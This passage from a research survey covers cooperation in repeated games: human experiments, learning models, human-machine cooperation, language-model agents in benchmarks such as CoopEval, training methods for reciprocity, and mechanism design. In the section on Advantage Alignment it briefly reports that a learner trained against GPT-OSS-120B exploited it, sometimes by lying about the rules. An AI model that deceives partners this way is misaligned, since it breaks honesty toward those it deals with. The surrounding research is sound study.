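The equilibrium threshold c/b predicts this behaviour only roughly. By the seventh game, 14% of participants cooperated in the first round where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, compared with 49% where it could. Cooperation varied widely among the games where it could be an equilibrium.

The threshold assumes that a player is certain the partner will play grim trigger. Suppose instead that the player thinks the partner plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. Against a grim-trigger partner, playing grim trigger earns (b − c)/(1 − δ) − b more than always defecting. Against a defector, it earns c less. The two strategies are equally good when

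$$q = \frac{c\,(1-\delta)}{\delta\,(b-c)}$$

In the running example, the required belief is 1/2 at δ = 0.5 and 1/8 at δ = 0.8. The same formula gave the share of tit-for-tat players needed for reciprocity to spread in a population. If the required belief is below 1/2, cooperation is risk-dominant, as defined earlier.

Risk dominance makes a large difference. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2024) reports average cooperation rates from a later collection of 161 laboratory sessions: 10.5% where cooperation was not an equilibrium, 18.6% where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, and 53.6% where it was risk-dominant. In the running example, the middle group corresponds to values of δ between 1/3 and 1/2, where people mostly defect even though cooperation is an equilibrium.

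The required belief also depends on how much a player loses by cooperating with a defector, which does not affect the equilibrium threshold. With δ = 0.875, lowering the sucker's payoff in the running example from −1 to −7 leaves the equilibrium threshold at 1/3 but raises the required belief from 1/14, about 7%, to 7/20, or 35%. Grim trigger still earns 13 more than always-defect against a cooperative partner, but against a defector it now earns 7 less instead of 1 less. In an experiment with equivalent payoffs, about a third of the 20 participants opened their seventh game with cooperation. In another experiment with the same δ, where the required belief was about 5%, 86% did.

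People can therefore defect often even when cooperation is risk-dominant. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it requires very little trust. They could not establish that the required belief is the best measure of that trust, because in their data it was closely correlated with another measure, the distance between δ and the value at which cooperation becomes risk-dominant.

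Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, tested the role of beliefs more directly by asking players in each round how likely their partner was to cooperate. Some games lasted exactly eight rounds, while others continued after each round with probability 7/8. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, players thought their partner was less than 60% likely to cooperate in the eighth round of the fixed-length game, compared with over 95% in the other game. Their beliefs were fairly accurate on average, but differed between players even after practice. Most players' strategies were best replies, or nearly so, to their own beliefs.

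This helps explain why cooperators and defectors can coexist for so long. A pessimist who always defects never finds out how a partner would respond to cooperation. In the fixed-length game, by contrast, players were slightly too optimistic about the last rounds, which slowed the collapse of cooperation that backward induction predicts. A little optimism can be enough to make cooperating worthwhile. In the running example, someone who plans to defect in the last round still gains by cooperating in the round before if that raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the last round by more than 1/3.

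### What people do after the first round

Theorems about evolution and Q-learning often favour win-stay, lose-shift, but people rarely play it. The table compares three strategies from earlier sections with the cooperation rates that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder report. Each pair gives the player's own last move, then the partner's.

| Last round | People | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
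|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C, D | 31% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| D, C | 33% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| D, D | 5% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

People's choices differ most from win-stay, lose-shift after mutual defection. Dal Bó and Fréchette likewise found that always-defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat accounted for most play, and that win-stay, lose-shift was never common.

Researchers disagree about whether the rates near one-third come from individuals randomizing or from a mixture of people with fixed strategies. Breitmoser argued in 2015 that most experienced players randomize after the first round. Dal Bó and Fréchette replied that, after players had finished four games, at least one of five fixed strategies fit every choice in 84% of cases, excluding one-round games. But many of these games were short, and a fixed strategy can easily fit two or three choices.

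The theorems may still predict when people cooperate, even if they are wrong about how. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) compared data from human experiments with simulations of Q-learners that remember one round, and found evidence that people and Q-learners learn to cooperate under similar conditions. The human experiments covered only a limited range of payoffs.

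### Predicting new experiments

A good theory should also predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder built a model for this with only six parameters. It assumes that people learn only their opening move. In later rounds, they cooperate almost always after mutual cooperation, about 36% of the time after exactly one player defected, and almost never after mutual defection.

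Let δ_RD be the value of δ at which cooperation becomes risk-dominant, which is 1/2 in the running example. The chance that a player opens with cooperation is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = -0.27 + 1.29\,(\delta-\delta_{RD}) + E$$

where E stands for the player's experience and starts at 0. After each game, the model adds 0.18 times the player's total payoff to E if the player opened with cooperation, and subtracts the same amount if the player opened with defection. The model scales payoffs so that mutual cooperation pays 1 per round and mutual defection pays 0, which means halving those in the running example.

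At δ = 0.8, a beginner opens with cooperation 53% of the time. If both players then cooperate for five rounds, the chance that the beginner opens the next game with cooperation rises to 74%. If the beginner instead exploits a cooperator once and both defect from then on, it falls to 46%. Successful cooperation has a larger effect because the player gains from it in every round rather than only once, as with exploitation.

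The researchers fitted the model to some sessions and predicted average cooperation in others, without using data on play in those other sessions. The model's squared error was 73% lower than that of a constant prediction, compared with 72% lower for the best machine-learning method. The model's predictions were typically off by about 12 percentage points. For groups of games left out of the fitting, the reductions in squared error were 80% for the model and 73% for machine learning. An earlier model, in *Predicting Human Cooperation* (2016), used 168,386 decisions and also predicted behaviour in experimental designs outside its calibration data.

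The newer model also suggests a limit on what anyone can predict. In sessions where δ was above δ_RD by at most 0.15, average cooperation mostly ranged from 15% to 70%. In simulations of one such game with groups of 14 identical learners, the middle 90% of groups cooperated between 0% and 79% of the time, even after 10,000 games. The differences came from chance in which learners met and how long their games lasted. For games like this, a theory should predict a range of outcomes, because a theorem that always selected cooperation, or always selected defection, would fit people badly.

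The model assumes that players respond only to their own payoffs, which may be too simple in other settings. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* analyses human data from a repeated prisoner's dilemma and finds that selfish learning can't explain behaviour when a player must choose between a higher payoff and a fairer division.

### Declining contributions in larger groups

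In public goods experiments, contributions typically start well above zero and fall over repeated rounds. Suppose there are four players and the experimenter doubles the common fund before dividing it equally. Each unit contributed then returns only half a unit to the contributor.

One explanation for the decline is *conditional cooperation*, meaning that people are willing to contribute if others do but want to give slightly less. If everyone contributes 90% of the previous round's average, a group that starts by contributing 50% of its money will contribute about 17% ten rounds later. The rival explanation is that many people are confused at first and contribute without realizing that it costs them money. They then learn from their own payoffs to contribute less, whether or not they care about the others.

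Both accounts predict that contributions fall over time, so observing the decline doesn't show which is right. Hiding other people's contributions would be more informative, because conditional cooperators, unlike payoff-based learners, need that information. Another test is to replace the partners with computers whose earnings go to nobody. Someone who understands the game then has no reason to contribute, but a confused player might still do so.

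The right design depends on which explanation of the decline is correct. If people are conditional cooperators, grouping generous people together could keep contributions high. If they are learning from their own payoffs, grouping would not stop the decline, and the designer would have to change the payoffs so that people earn more by contributing than by not contributing.

Neither explanation is complete in this simple form. Dal Bó and Fréchette report an experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues in which contributions fell more from the first round to the last when players knew in advance which round would be last than when the game ended at random. People who reacted only to past contributions or past payoffs would not respond to a known ending.

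### Playing with a machine

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms across a wide range of two-player games. Algorithms that minimize regret did poorly, as the proof about regret in the donation game suggests they would. S++ performed best overall. It chooses among ready-made strategies, considering only those that might reach its aspiration level, which it adjusts with experience as the aspiration learners described earlier do.

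S++ quickly learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but not reliably with people. In four repeated games, S++ and a human partner both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. People did not cooperate consistently with each other either.

Crandall and colleagues then added *cheap talk*, meaning messages that don't bind the players or change the payoffs. The new algorithm, S#, could propose a plan, threaten its partner and respond to proposals. In the final study, with 66 participants and three games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* also notes that, without messages, S# often fails to establish cooperation with people. The messages did not remove the incentive to defect in a single round, but they may have worked by raising players' trust above the level that cooperation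 requires.

Pairs of S# agents cooperated more than pairs of people. S# usually kept cooperating once cooperation was established, and it usually did what it had said it would do. Many people failed to keep their word or broke off successful cooperation, and breaking it off almost always lowered their own payoff. Crandall and colleagues estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as S# pairs if people had behaved like S# in these two respects.

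In those games the computer interface hid the partner's identity. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested whether identity mattered. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either another person or S++, and told about half of them the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

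People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the algorithm S++ and 41% with a human partner. But believing that the partner was a machine reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel the algorithm's advantage. The researchers detected no effect of this belief in the first round. In the second and third, people cooperated less with a supposed machine even when its previous moves were the same as those of a supposed human. The gap did not close with experience. Telling another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the machine like a human made no noticeable difference.

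The size of this bias varies across cultures. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that people's tendency to exploit cooperative machines, called *algorithm exploitation*, is absent in some cultures.

### How to put the bias into a model

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect less cooperation from them. In the formula for the required belief, q would then be lower for machines than for people. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people consider other humans more cooperative than artificial agents.

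Expectations alone are probably not enough, though. Aoyagi and colleagues mention an experiment by Duffy and colleagues in which people knew that their computer partner was playing grim trigger, yet still failed to choose the best reply. People may also care less about a machine's payoff. If a player gives the partner's payoff a weight of w, as in the previous section, the required belief becomes

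$$q = \frac{(1-\delta)\,(c-wb)}{\delta\,(1+w)\,(b-c)}$$

In the running example with δ = 0.5, suppose a player has w = 0.2 for people and w = 0 for machines. To cooperate, they must believe that their partner's chance of cooperating is at least 1/6 for a person and at least 1/2 for a machine. If they think each partner has a 1/3 chance of cooperating, they will cooperate with the person and defect against the machine. Better information about the machine's behaviour would lead them to cooperate with it only if it raised their estimate for the machine above 1/2.

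Both terms would normally affect the first round too, where Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found no clear difference. A model should therefore also let people respond differently to the same move depending on who made it. The learning model above would need separate cooperation rates for human and machine partners after each outcome, and these rates would have to differ between countries.

The evolutionary models that Mu and colleagues reviewed leave out this bias. Adding it would require strategies that can treat people and machines differently. If the machines always cooperate, players' self-interest alone is enough to spread those that defect against them, because defecting saves c in every round and loses nothing. If the machines play grim trigger and δ = 0.8, defecting against them earns 3 in total and cooperating earns 10, so imitation of successful players should eliminate the bias.

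S++ is more forgiving than grim trigger but still punishes prolonged defection, and people who cooperated more with it tended to earn more (correlation 0.58). The bias nevertheless lasted all 50 rounds. A model in which people copy whatever earns the most would have difficulty explaining this unless people learned very slowly or valued a machine's payoff less than a person's.

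## Which findings about language-model agents must a theory reproduce?

A language-model agent can play an unfamiliar game from a written description, so researchers can test the same agent under repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. This is hard to do with learners built for one game. Tewolde and colleagues compared the four mechanisms this way in CoopEval, and also proved that all four can sustain cooperation in equilibrium.

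### Equal in theory, unequal in practice

They tested six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Each model played every combination of partners in four dilemmas:

- a prisoner's dilemma;
- a public goods game for three players;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who may keep the returns;
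- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 and the cheaper one gains at the other's expense.

The prompt omitted the games' names and instructed each agent to maximize its own points. Under repetition and reputation, play continued after each round with probability 0.8, and agents saw the last three rounds. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates fully.

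| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's own record) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation (also earlier partners' records) | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
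| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost always, as theory predicts for selfish players. But the theorem does not explain why contracts scored more than three times as high as the fuller reputation system.

The incentives compared earlier explain part of the difference, because mediation and contracts require less trust than repetition. But reputation requires about as much patience as repetition and still did much worse. Agents under reputation even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. (Only first-round partners lack a record, so this may simply reflect a decline in cooperation over time.)

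The agents also avoided the equilibrium in which everyone rejects every proposal. In most combinations of game and mechanism, they unanimously approved at least one of their proposed mediators or contracts 70–90% of the time.

Contracts raised the average payoff but did not protect every player who signed. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each gets when everyone cooperates. Both averages varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that a contract protects a player only if its terms are good.

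The last column of the table comes from simulated selection. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and used replicator dynamics to let those with higher payoffs spread. Repetition then scored almost as well as contracts, so the mix of models caused much of its earlier shortfall. They could not run this simulation for reputation, where a model's payoff depends on the whole population. The simulation also assumes a very large population and excludes new models designed to exploit the survivors.

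Selection also rarely favoured aggressive strategies written by newer models. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, asked four Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-Max, for equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In simulated populations of 12 that began with equal shares of each type, aggressive strategies took over in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek. Without selection, they would have taken over in a third of runs. The experiment tested how well each type of strategy does, not which type a model would choose.

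### A weak response to the future

CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff. Scores in that game therefore equal the cooperation rate, with earlier rounds weighted more heavily. Tewolde and colleagues repeated the experiment with other continuation probabilities:

| | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required belief that a repeated partner will reciprocate | 43% | 25% | 11% |
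| Cooperation under repetition | 86% | 77% | 84% |
| Cooperation under reputation (partner's own record) | 54% | 41% | 32% |
| Cooperation under reputation (also earlier partners' records) | 47% | 36% | 41% |

The first row uses the formula from the experiments with people. Cooperation requires much less trust as δ rises from 0.7 to 0.9, but the agents' cooperation rate under repetition hardly changed. People respond strongly to this difference once they have some practice. With the simpler reputation system, the agents cooperated less as the future became more important, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

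Some of that fall may come from how the researchers calculated the averages. They played a fixed number of rounds and weighted each round by its chance of occurring, so the first three rounds count for about 66% of the result at δ = 0.7 but only 27% at δ = 0.9. If agents cooperated 60% of the time in those rounds and 20% afterwards at both values of δ, the reported rate would still fall from 46% to 31%. Comparing cooperation round by round would show whether the agents responded to δ.

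More history also reduced cooperation under reputation, though not steadily. With records of two, three and four rounds, cooperation rates were 49%, 41% and 42% under the simpler system and 54%, 36% and 41% under the fuller one. Cooperation under repetition showed no such trend. Tewolde and colleagues note that *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), a study of Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, also found that history length had little effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

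Much longer histories can reduce cooperation even with a fixed partner. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested seven older open-weight models in four games lasting up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when shown the last two rounds, but only 21% when shown the last 80.

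Liu and colleagues replaced the record of play with an invented cooperative one of the same length, to separate the effect of the history's length from that of its content. Cooperation largely recovered, so long prompts alone did not cause the decline. A longer record keeps old defections in the prompt, where they can still affect later choices, much as they do under grim trigger. Removing explicit reasoning also often reduced the decline.

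### A weak response to the stakes

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found a similar insensitivity in models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, both newer than any model in CoopEval. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining money with probability p. If each player contributes an equal share of 20, the group meets the target and each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so the group should meet the target only if p is above 1/2.

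Each group consisted of six copies of one model. The table gives the average contribution per player.

| Model | p = 0 | p = 0, told to maximize own payoff | p = 0.1, told the same | p = 0.9, told the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
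| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

When there is no risk of catastrophe (p = 0), contributing helps nobody, yet four of the five models contributed under the ordinary prompt. Stating the goal mostly stopped this in three of those four, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then raised its contribution from a small amount at low risk to an equal share at high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain contributing a full share at p = 0.1, but not contributing at p = 0.

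The models also did not always act on what they could work out. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which of two plans had the higher payoff, and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions under the ordinary prompt stayed almost the same. A theory that predicts play from beliefs about payoffs would not reproduce this result.

Selection gave a less encouraging result here than in CoopEval. Within a group, whoever contributes least always keeps the most. In a simulated population of six agents, selection therefore favoured Qwen, which often stopped contributing in the last round. At p = 0.9, the resulting groups met the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of a randomly chosen model. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini, which contributed equal shares, at moderate and high risk. CoopEval's simulation resembles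 the larger population, so its result may not hold when only a few agents compete.

### Reasoning and training

Earlier experiments suggested that reasoning itself makes models selfish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared older models with and without reasoning, running each game 100 times. In a single-round public goods game, GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time and the reasoning model o1 20%. Prompting GPT-4o to reason through 15 steps cut its rate to 33%. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) also reported free-riding by reasoning models.

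Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. Li and Shirado told the agents only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would repeat, so these results do not show that o1 failed to understand repeated games.

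Later results suggest that reasoning is less decisive in whether models cooperate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation in Li and Shirado's public goods game fell only from 99% to 93% with extended thinking. In CoopEval, the newer models without reasoning also defected. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models.

A model's developer may matter more to cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found that the developer predicted cooperation better than any of these. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed across several generations of small models, falling from 50% to 1.5% for OpenAI and rising from 8% to 57% for Google.

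In the last round of a ten-round game, when defection can no longer be punished, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus's behaviour seems to conflict with the near-universal defection in CoopEval's single-round games. The instructions may explain some of the difference, since CoopEval's prompt included an instruction to maximize points, while Affonso's published sample prompt gives only the rules, payoffs and history. Running both prompts on the same models would help show whether they do.

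### Shared resources

Language models have also struggled in games where overuse damages the environment. The best-known is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its agents, often five, repeatedly harvest from a shared fishery and talk between harvests. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups in the original study, which used models of the time, failed to preserve the resource.

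*Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version of the game in which agents can't discuss their harvests. The pool holds up to 100 units. After each harvest the remainder doubles, up to that limit, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. Five agents can take 10 units each every round indefinitely, because the 50 they leave grow back to 100.

Suppose one agent takes 11 units once. The next round starts with 98 units, and the group must take 2 fewer to restore the pool. If all five agents share the cut equally, the agent who took 11 gains 1 and loses 0.4. If nobody cuts back, the shortfall doubles every round and the pool runs out in the seventh. Equal sharing therefore lasts only if the group notices small shortfalls and corrects them. A collapse is permanent, so Dutta's folk theorem for changing environments does not apply.

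Letting agents write their own rules does not always help. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents wrote laws as short programs and voted on them. When the fishery could no longer support all five agents, they drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing a member, but almost never passed them. CoopEval's agents, by contrast, readily approved contracts. The theorem covers only outcomes that every player prefers, and an agent would be unlikely to prefer its own removal.

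### Telling the explanations apart

Three explanations could account for most of these results, and they predict different things in experiments that researchers could run with existing models.

| Explanation | Evidence that fits | Evidence that does not | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents cooperate when it requires little trust | mediation and contracts did best | repetition did equally well at every δ tested | lower the payoff for being exploited; cooperation should fall even though the equilibrium threshold stays the same |
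| Agents follow habits from training | cooperation varies by developer; models pay when there is no risk | the same agents defect without a mechanism and cooperate under contracts | set δ below c/b; habitual cooperators should continue although steady cooperation is not an equilibrium |
| Agents use records badly | adding earlier partners' records reduced cooperation | both reputation systems worked in a stag hunt | replace the record with a correct label, "good" or "bad"; cooperation should rise |

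In CoopEval's stag hunt check, payoffs averaged 4.96 and 4.89 out of 5 under the two reputation systems, compared with 3.67 without a mechanism. Reputation therefore failed mainly where agents could gain by exploiting a cooperator. This pattern weakens the third explanation but does not rule it out, because agents who all cooperate never have to judge whether a defection was justified.

CoopEval tested only δ values above c/b, which is 1/2 in its prisoner's dilemma, so its results cannot show whether agents would stop cooperating if δ were too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

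### Training models to reciprocate

Developers can also change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a particular task. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences from a public goods game. With an 80-round history, cooperation rose in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have partly learned to cooperate, not only to think ahead.

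Ordinary reinforcement learning has the opposite effect. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several older open models to maximize their own rewards in three dilemmas, and all the models became greedy.

Piche and colleagues then adapted Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method mentioned earlier. An *advantage* is how much better an outcome was than the agent expected. Ordinary training reinforces a move according to the agent's own advantage A¹. The new method reinforces it according to

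$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

where A² is the partner's advantage and β is a weight that the designer sets. If the agent has recently done better than expected, this favours moves that help the partner. If it has done worse, it favours moves that hurt the partner.

In the running example, suppose both players cooperate half the time and only immediate payoffs count. Cooperating puts the agent 0.5 below its average payoff and the partner 1.5 above. Training then reinforces cooperation if βγ times the sum of past advantages exceeds 1/3, which again equals c/b. The agent's payoff in the previous round was 1 or 2 above average if the partner cooperated and 1 or 2 below if the partner defected. So with β = 1 and γ close to 1, the agent learns to reciprocate.

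The hardest of the three dilemmas was a negotiation in which agents exchange messages about how much they value some coins and then divide them. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in three ways:

| Training | Payoff with a copy of itself | Payoff against an ordinarily trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (own reward) | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

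Agents trained on the summed rewards cooperated best but were exploited worst. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated somewhat less but avoided most of that exploitation. A new learner trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, while one trained against GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about the rules.

Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs nevertheless ended with the agents playing greedily, and all three training runs with another model, Olmo 3, failed. Piche and colleagues tested their agents against greedy and learning opponents but did not prove a limit on how much a cleverer opponent could take from the agents.

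## How can theory guide the design of better mechanisms?

A condition such as γ > c/b becomes a design rule when a designer can change the quantities in it. Suppose a platform hosts Q-learning agents that play the running example with γ = 0.6, so an interaction lasts two and a half rounds on average. If the same two agents keep meeting, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift both pass the stability test, because they require γ to exceed 1/3 and 1/2 respectively. If partners change every round, cooperation depends on reputation, and Geng and colleagues require γq to exceed c/b, where q is the probability that an agent sees its partner's past behaviour. With c/b = 1/3, q must be at least 56%.

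Passing the test does not make cooperation likely. At γ = 0.6, the smallest margin is 0.2 for win-stay, lose-shift and 1 for always-defect, so by Meylahn and Schäfer's rule of thumb, learners should spend most of their time defecting. The margin for win-stay, lose-shift is (b − c)(1 + γ) − b, which at b = 3 stays below 1 however high γ is. Longer relationships alone therefore cannot lift it above the margin for always-defect, but raising b above about 4.3 at γ = 0.6 can.

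### Trading one quantity for another

Suppose the platform with changing partners can show reputations only 40% of the time. Then γqb is 0.72, which is less than the cost of 1. Any one of these changes would bring the agents to the threshold:

| Change | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of reputations, q | 40% | 56% |
| Horizon, γ | 0.6 (2.5 rounds on average) | 0.83 (6 rounds) |
| Benefit, b | 3 | 4.17 |
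| Bonus for each cooperative move | 0 | 0.28 |
| Fine for each defection that the platform observes (40% of them) | 0 | 0.70 |

Because γ, q and b multiply each other, raising any one of them by 39% has the same effect, so the designer can choose whichever is easiest to raise by that proportion. The designer can also combine changes, for example by raising visibility to about 47% and γ to about 0.71. But neither q nor γ can exceed 1, so at γ = 0.3 and b = 3 even perfect visibility would not be enough.

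The platform pays the bonus every time an agent cooperates, so the bonus can cost more than the fine. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studied a planning agent that adds rewards and penalties to learners' payoffs. Rewarding cooperation cost less than punishing defection only when cooperation was rarer than defection. A platform might therefore start with bonuses and switch to fines once most agents cooperate. It could not stop using incentives altogether, since the planner had to keep intervening occasionally in every game tested except the stag hunt.

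In a group, the designer can also change the number of players. In Geng and colleagues' public goods game with two states and multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2, the group must be smaller than 2.8 + 1.6γ. At γ = 0.6 the limit is 3.76, so three players can sustain cooperation and four cannot. The designer could use groups of three, or keep four players and raise γ above 0.75, which means more than four rounds on average. No γ would be enough for five. (Geng and colleagues also require 1.6γ to be at least 1. Here it is 0.96, but a direct calculation shows that three players would still restore the better state.)

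Different people may control different parts of the effective discount factor γ. If the platform ends an interaction with probability 1/3 after each round, and a developer has set an agent's own discount factor to 0.9, the effective γ is 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6. The platform can change only the probability of ending, and the developer can change only the agent's own discount factor.

### A design procedure

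The platform with changing partners can serve to illustrate an order of work.

1. **State the partner class.** The reputation condition covers Q-learners that must defect against partners they know to be bad. It does not cover people, or agents that can choose how to treat bad partners.
2. **Choose the grade of guarantee.** If the agents already cooperate when the platform opens, stability may be enough. If they start by defecting, the designer needs convergence or selection. If anyone can join, the designer also needs a limit on what a cooperator can lose.
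3. **Derive the condition.** Here it is γqb > c, and it establishes stability only. The designer should leave some room above the threshold, because estimates of q and b will be wrong.
4. **Predict the outcome before running the experiment.** At b = 3, cooperation should survive at 65% visibility and collapse at 50%. At b = 5 the threshold should fall to 33%, so cooperation should survive at 50%. The second prediction is the better test, since almost any theory implies that more visibility helps.
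5. **Test outside the assumptions.** The designer can add other learning methods, false reports and agents that return under a new name.

Re-registration could defeat the whole scheme, because an agent could defect and then re-register to escape its bad reputation. To deter this, the platform could charge a fee for each new registration. If paid in the next round, the fee would have to exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A probation period for newcomers would work similarly, like the hazing that deters players from restarting relationships.

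Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, followed a similar order. They asked how many bots a designer should place at random in a network where everyone else copies successful neighbours. Each bot cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. If everyone has k neighbours and the game affects copying only slightly, cooperation is favoured when the bots' share of the network exceeds

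$$\frac{(c/b)\,k-1}{k-1}$$

With four neighbours and b/c = 3, the threshold share of bots is 1/9, or about 11%. Without bots, b/c would have to exceed 4. Bots that do nothing also help, because they leave each person with fewer neighbours who might defect, but their share has to exceed a third.

In this example, Fu and colleagues' formula predicts that cooperation peaks when bots make up about 45% of the network. Beyond that, additional bots separate cooperators from one another and leave defectors with fewer cooperators to copy. Simulations agreed well with the formula until bots made up more than half of the network. Theory guided this design from the start, but the guarantee is modest. With 11% bots, cooperators make up just over half of the other players in the long run. Fu and colleagues have not yet tested the design with people, who may not copy their neighbours in this way.

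### Planners that recommend links

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), groups of 16 people played 15 rounds of a game in which each cooperator paid 0.05 per neighbour to give each neighbour 0.1. After every round, a planner recommended making or breaking links between players, who could refuse. The planner was a neural network that had learned by trial and error on simulated players, whose behaviour was fitted to data from people.

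| Planner | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|
| No changes to links | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 57.0% |
| Rule that separates defectors from cooperators | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 77.7% |

Cooperation across all groups had started at about 70%, so only the trained planner improved on the starting level. The rule in the third row came from earlier work that relied more on theory. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Shirado and Christakis placed bots among 1,024 people to reshape their links locally, and cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. The bots were meant to protect cooperators and to punish defectors by excluding them.

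The trained planner connected cooperators to each other, broke links between defectors, and early in the game linked many defectors to cooperators. Instead of being excluded, defectors ended up in small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators.

McKee and colleagues developed the theory afterwards, by writing down the pattern as a simple rule that depends only on the players' last moves and the round number. For example, it recommends breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector with probability 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. With 14 new groups, this rule worked as well as the neural network. A planner that produced equally dense networks but ignored players' moves failed, so density was not the reason for the rule's success.

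These results don't fit the theorems on networks. With b/c = 2, the simple network rule would require fewer than two neighbours per player, but some of the trained planner's groups became fully connected. Defectors also earned more than cooperators on average throughout the game, so cooperation should have fallen if people simply copied whoever earned most. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity matter too. Fifteen rounds may be too few for people to notice that defecting earns more, so the design needs a longer test before anyone relies on it.

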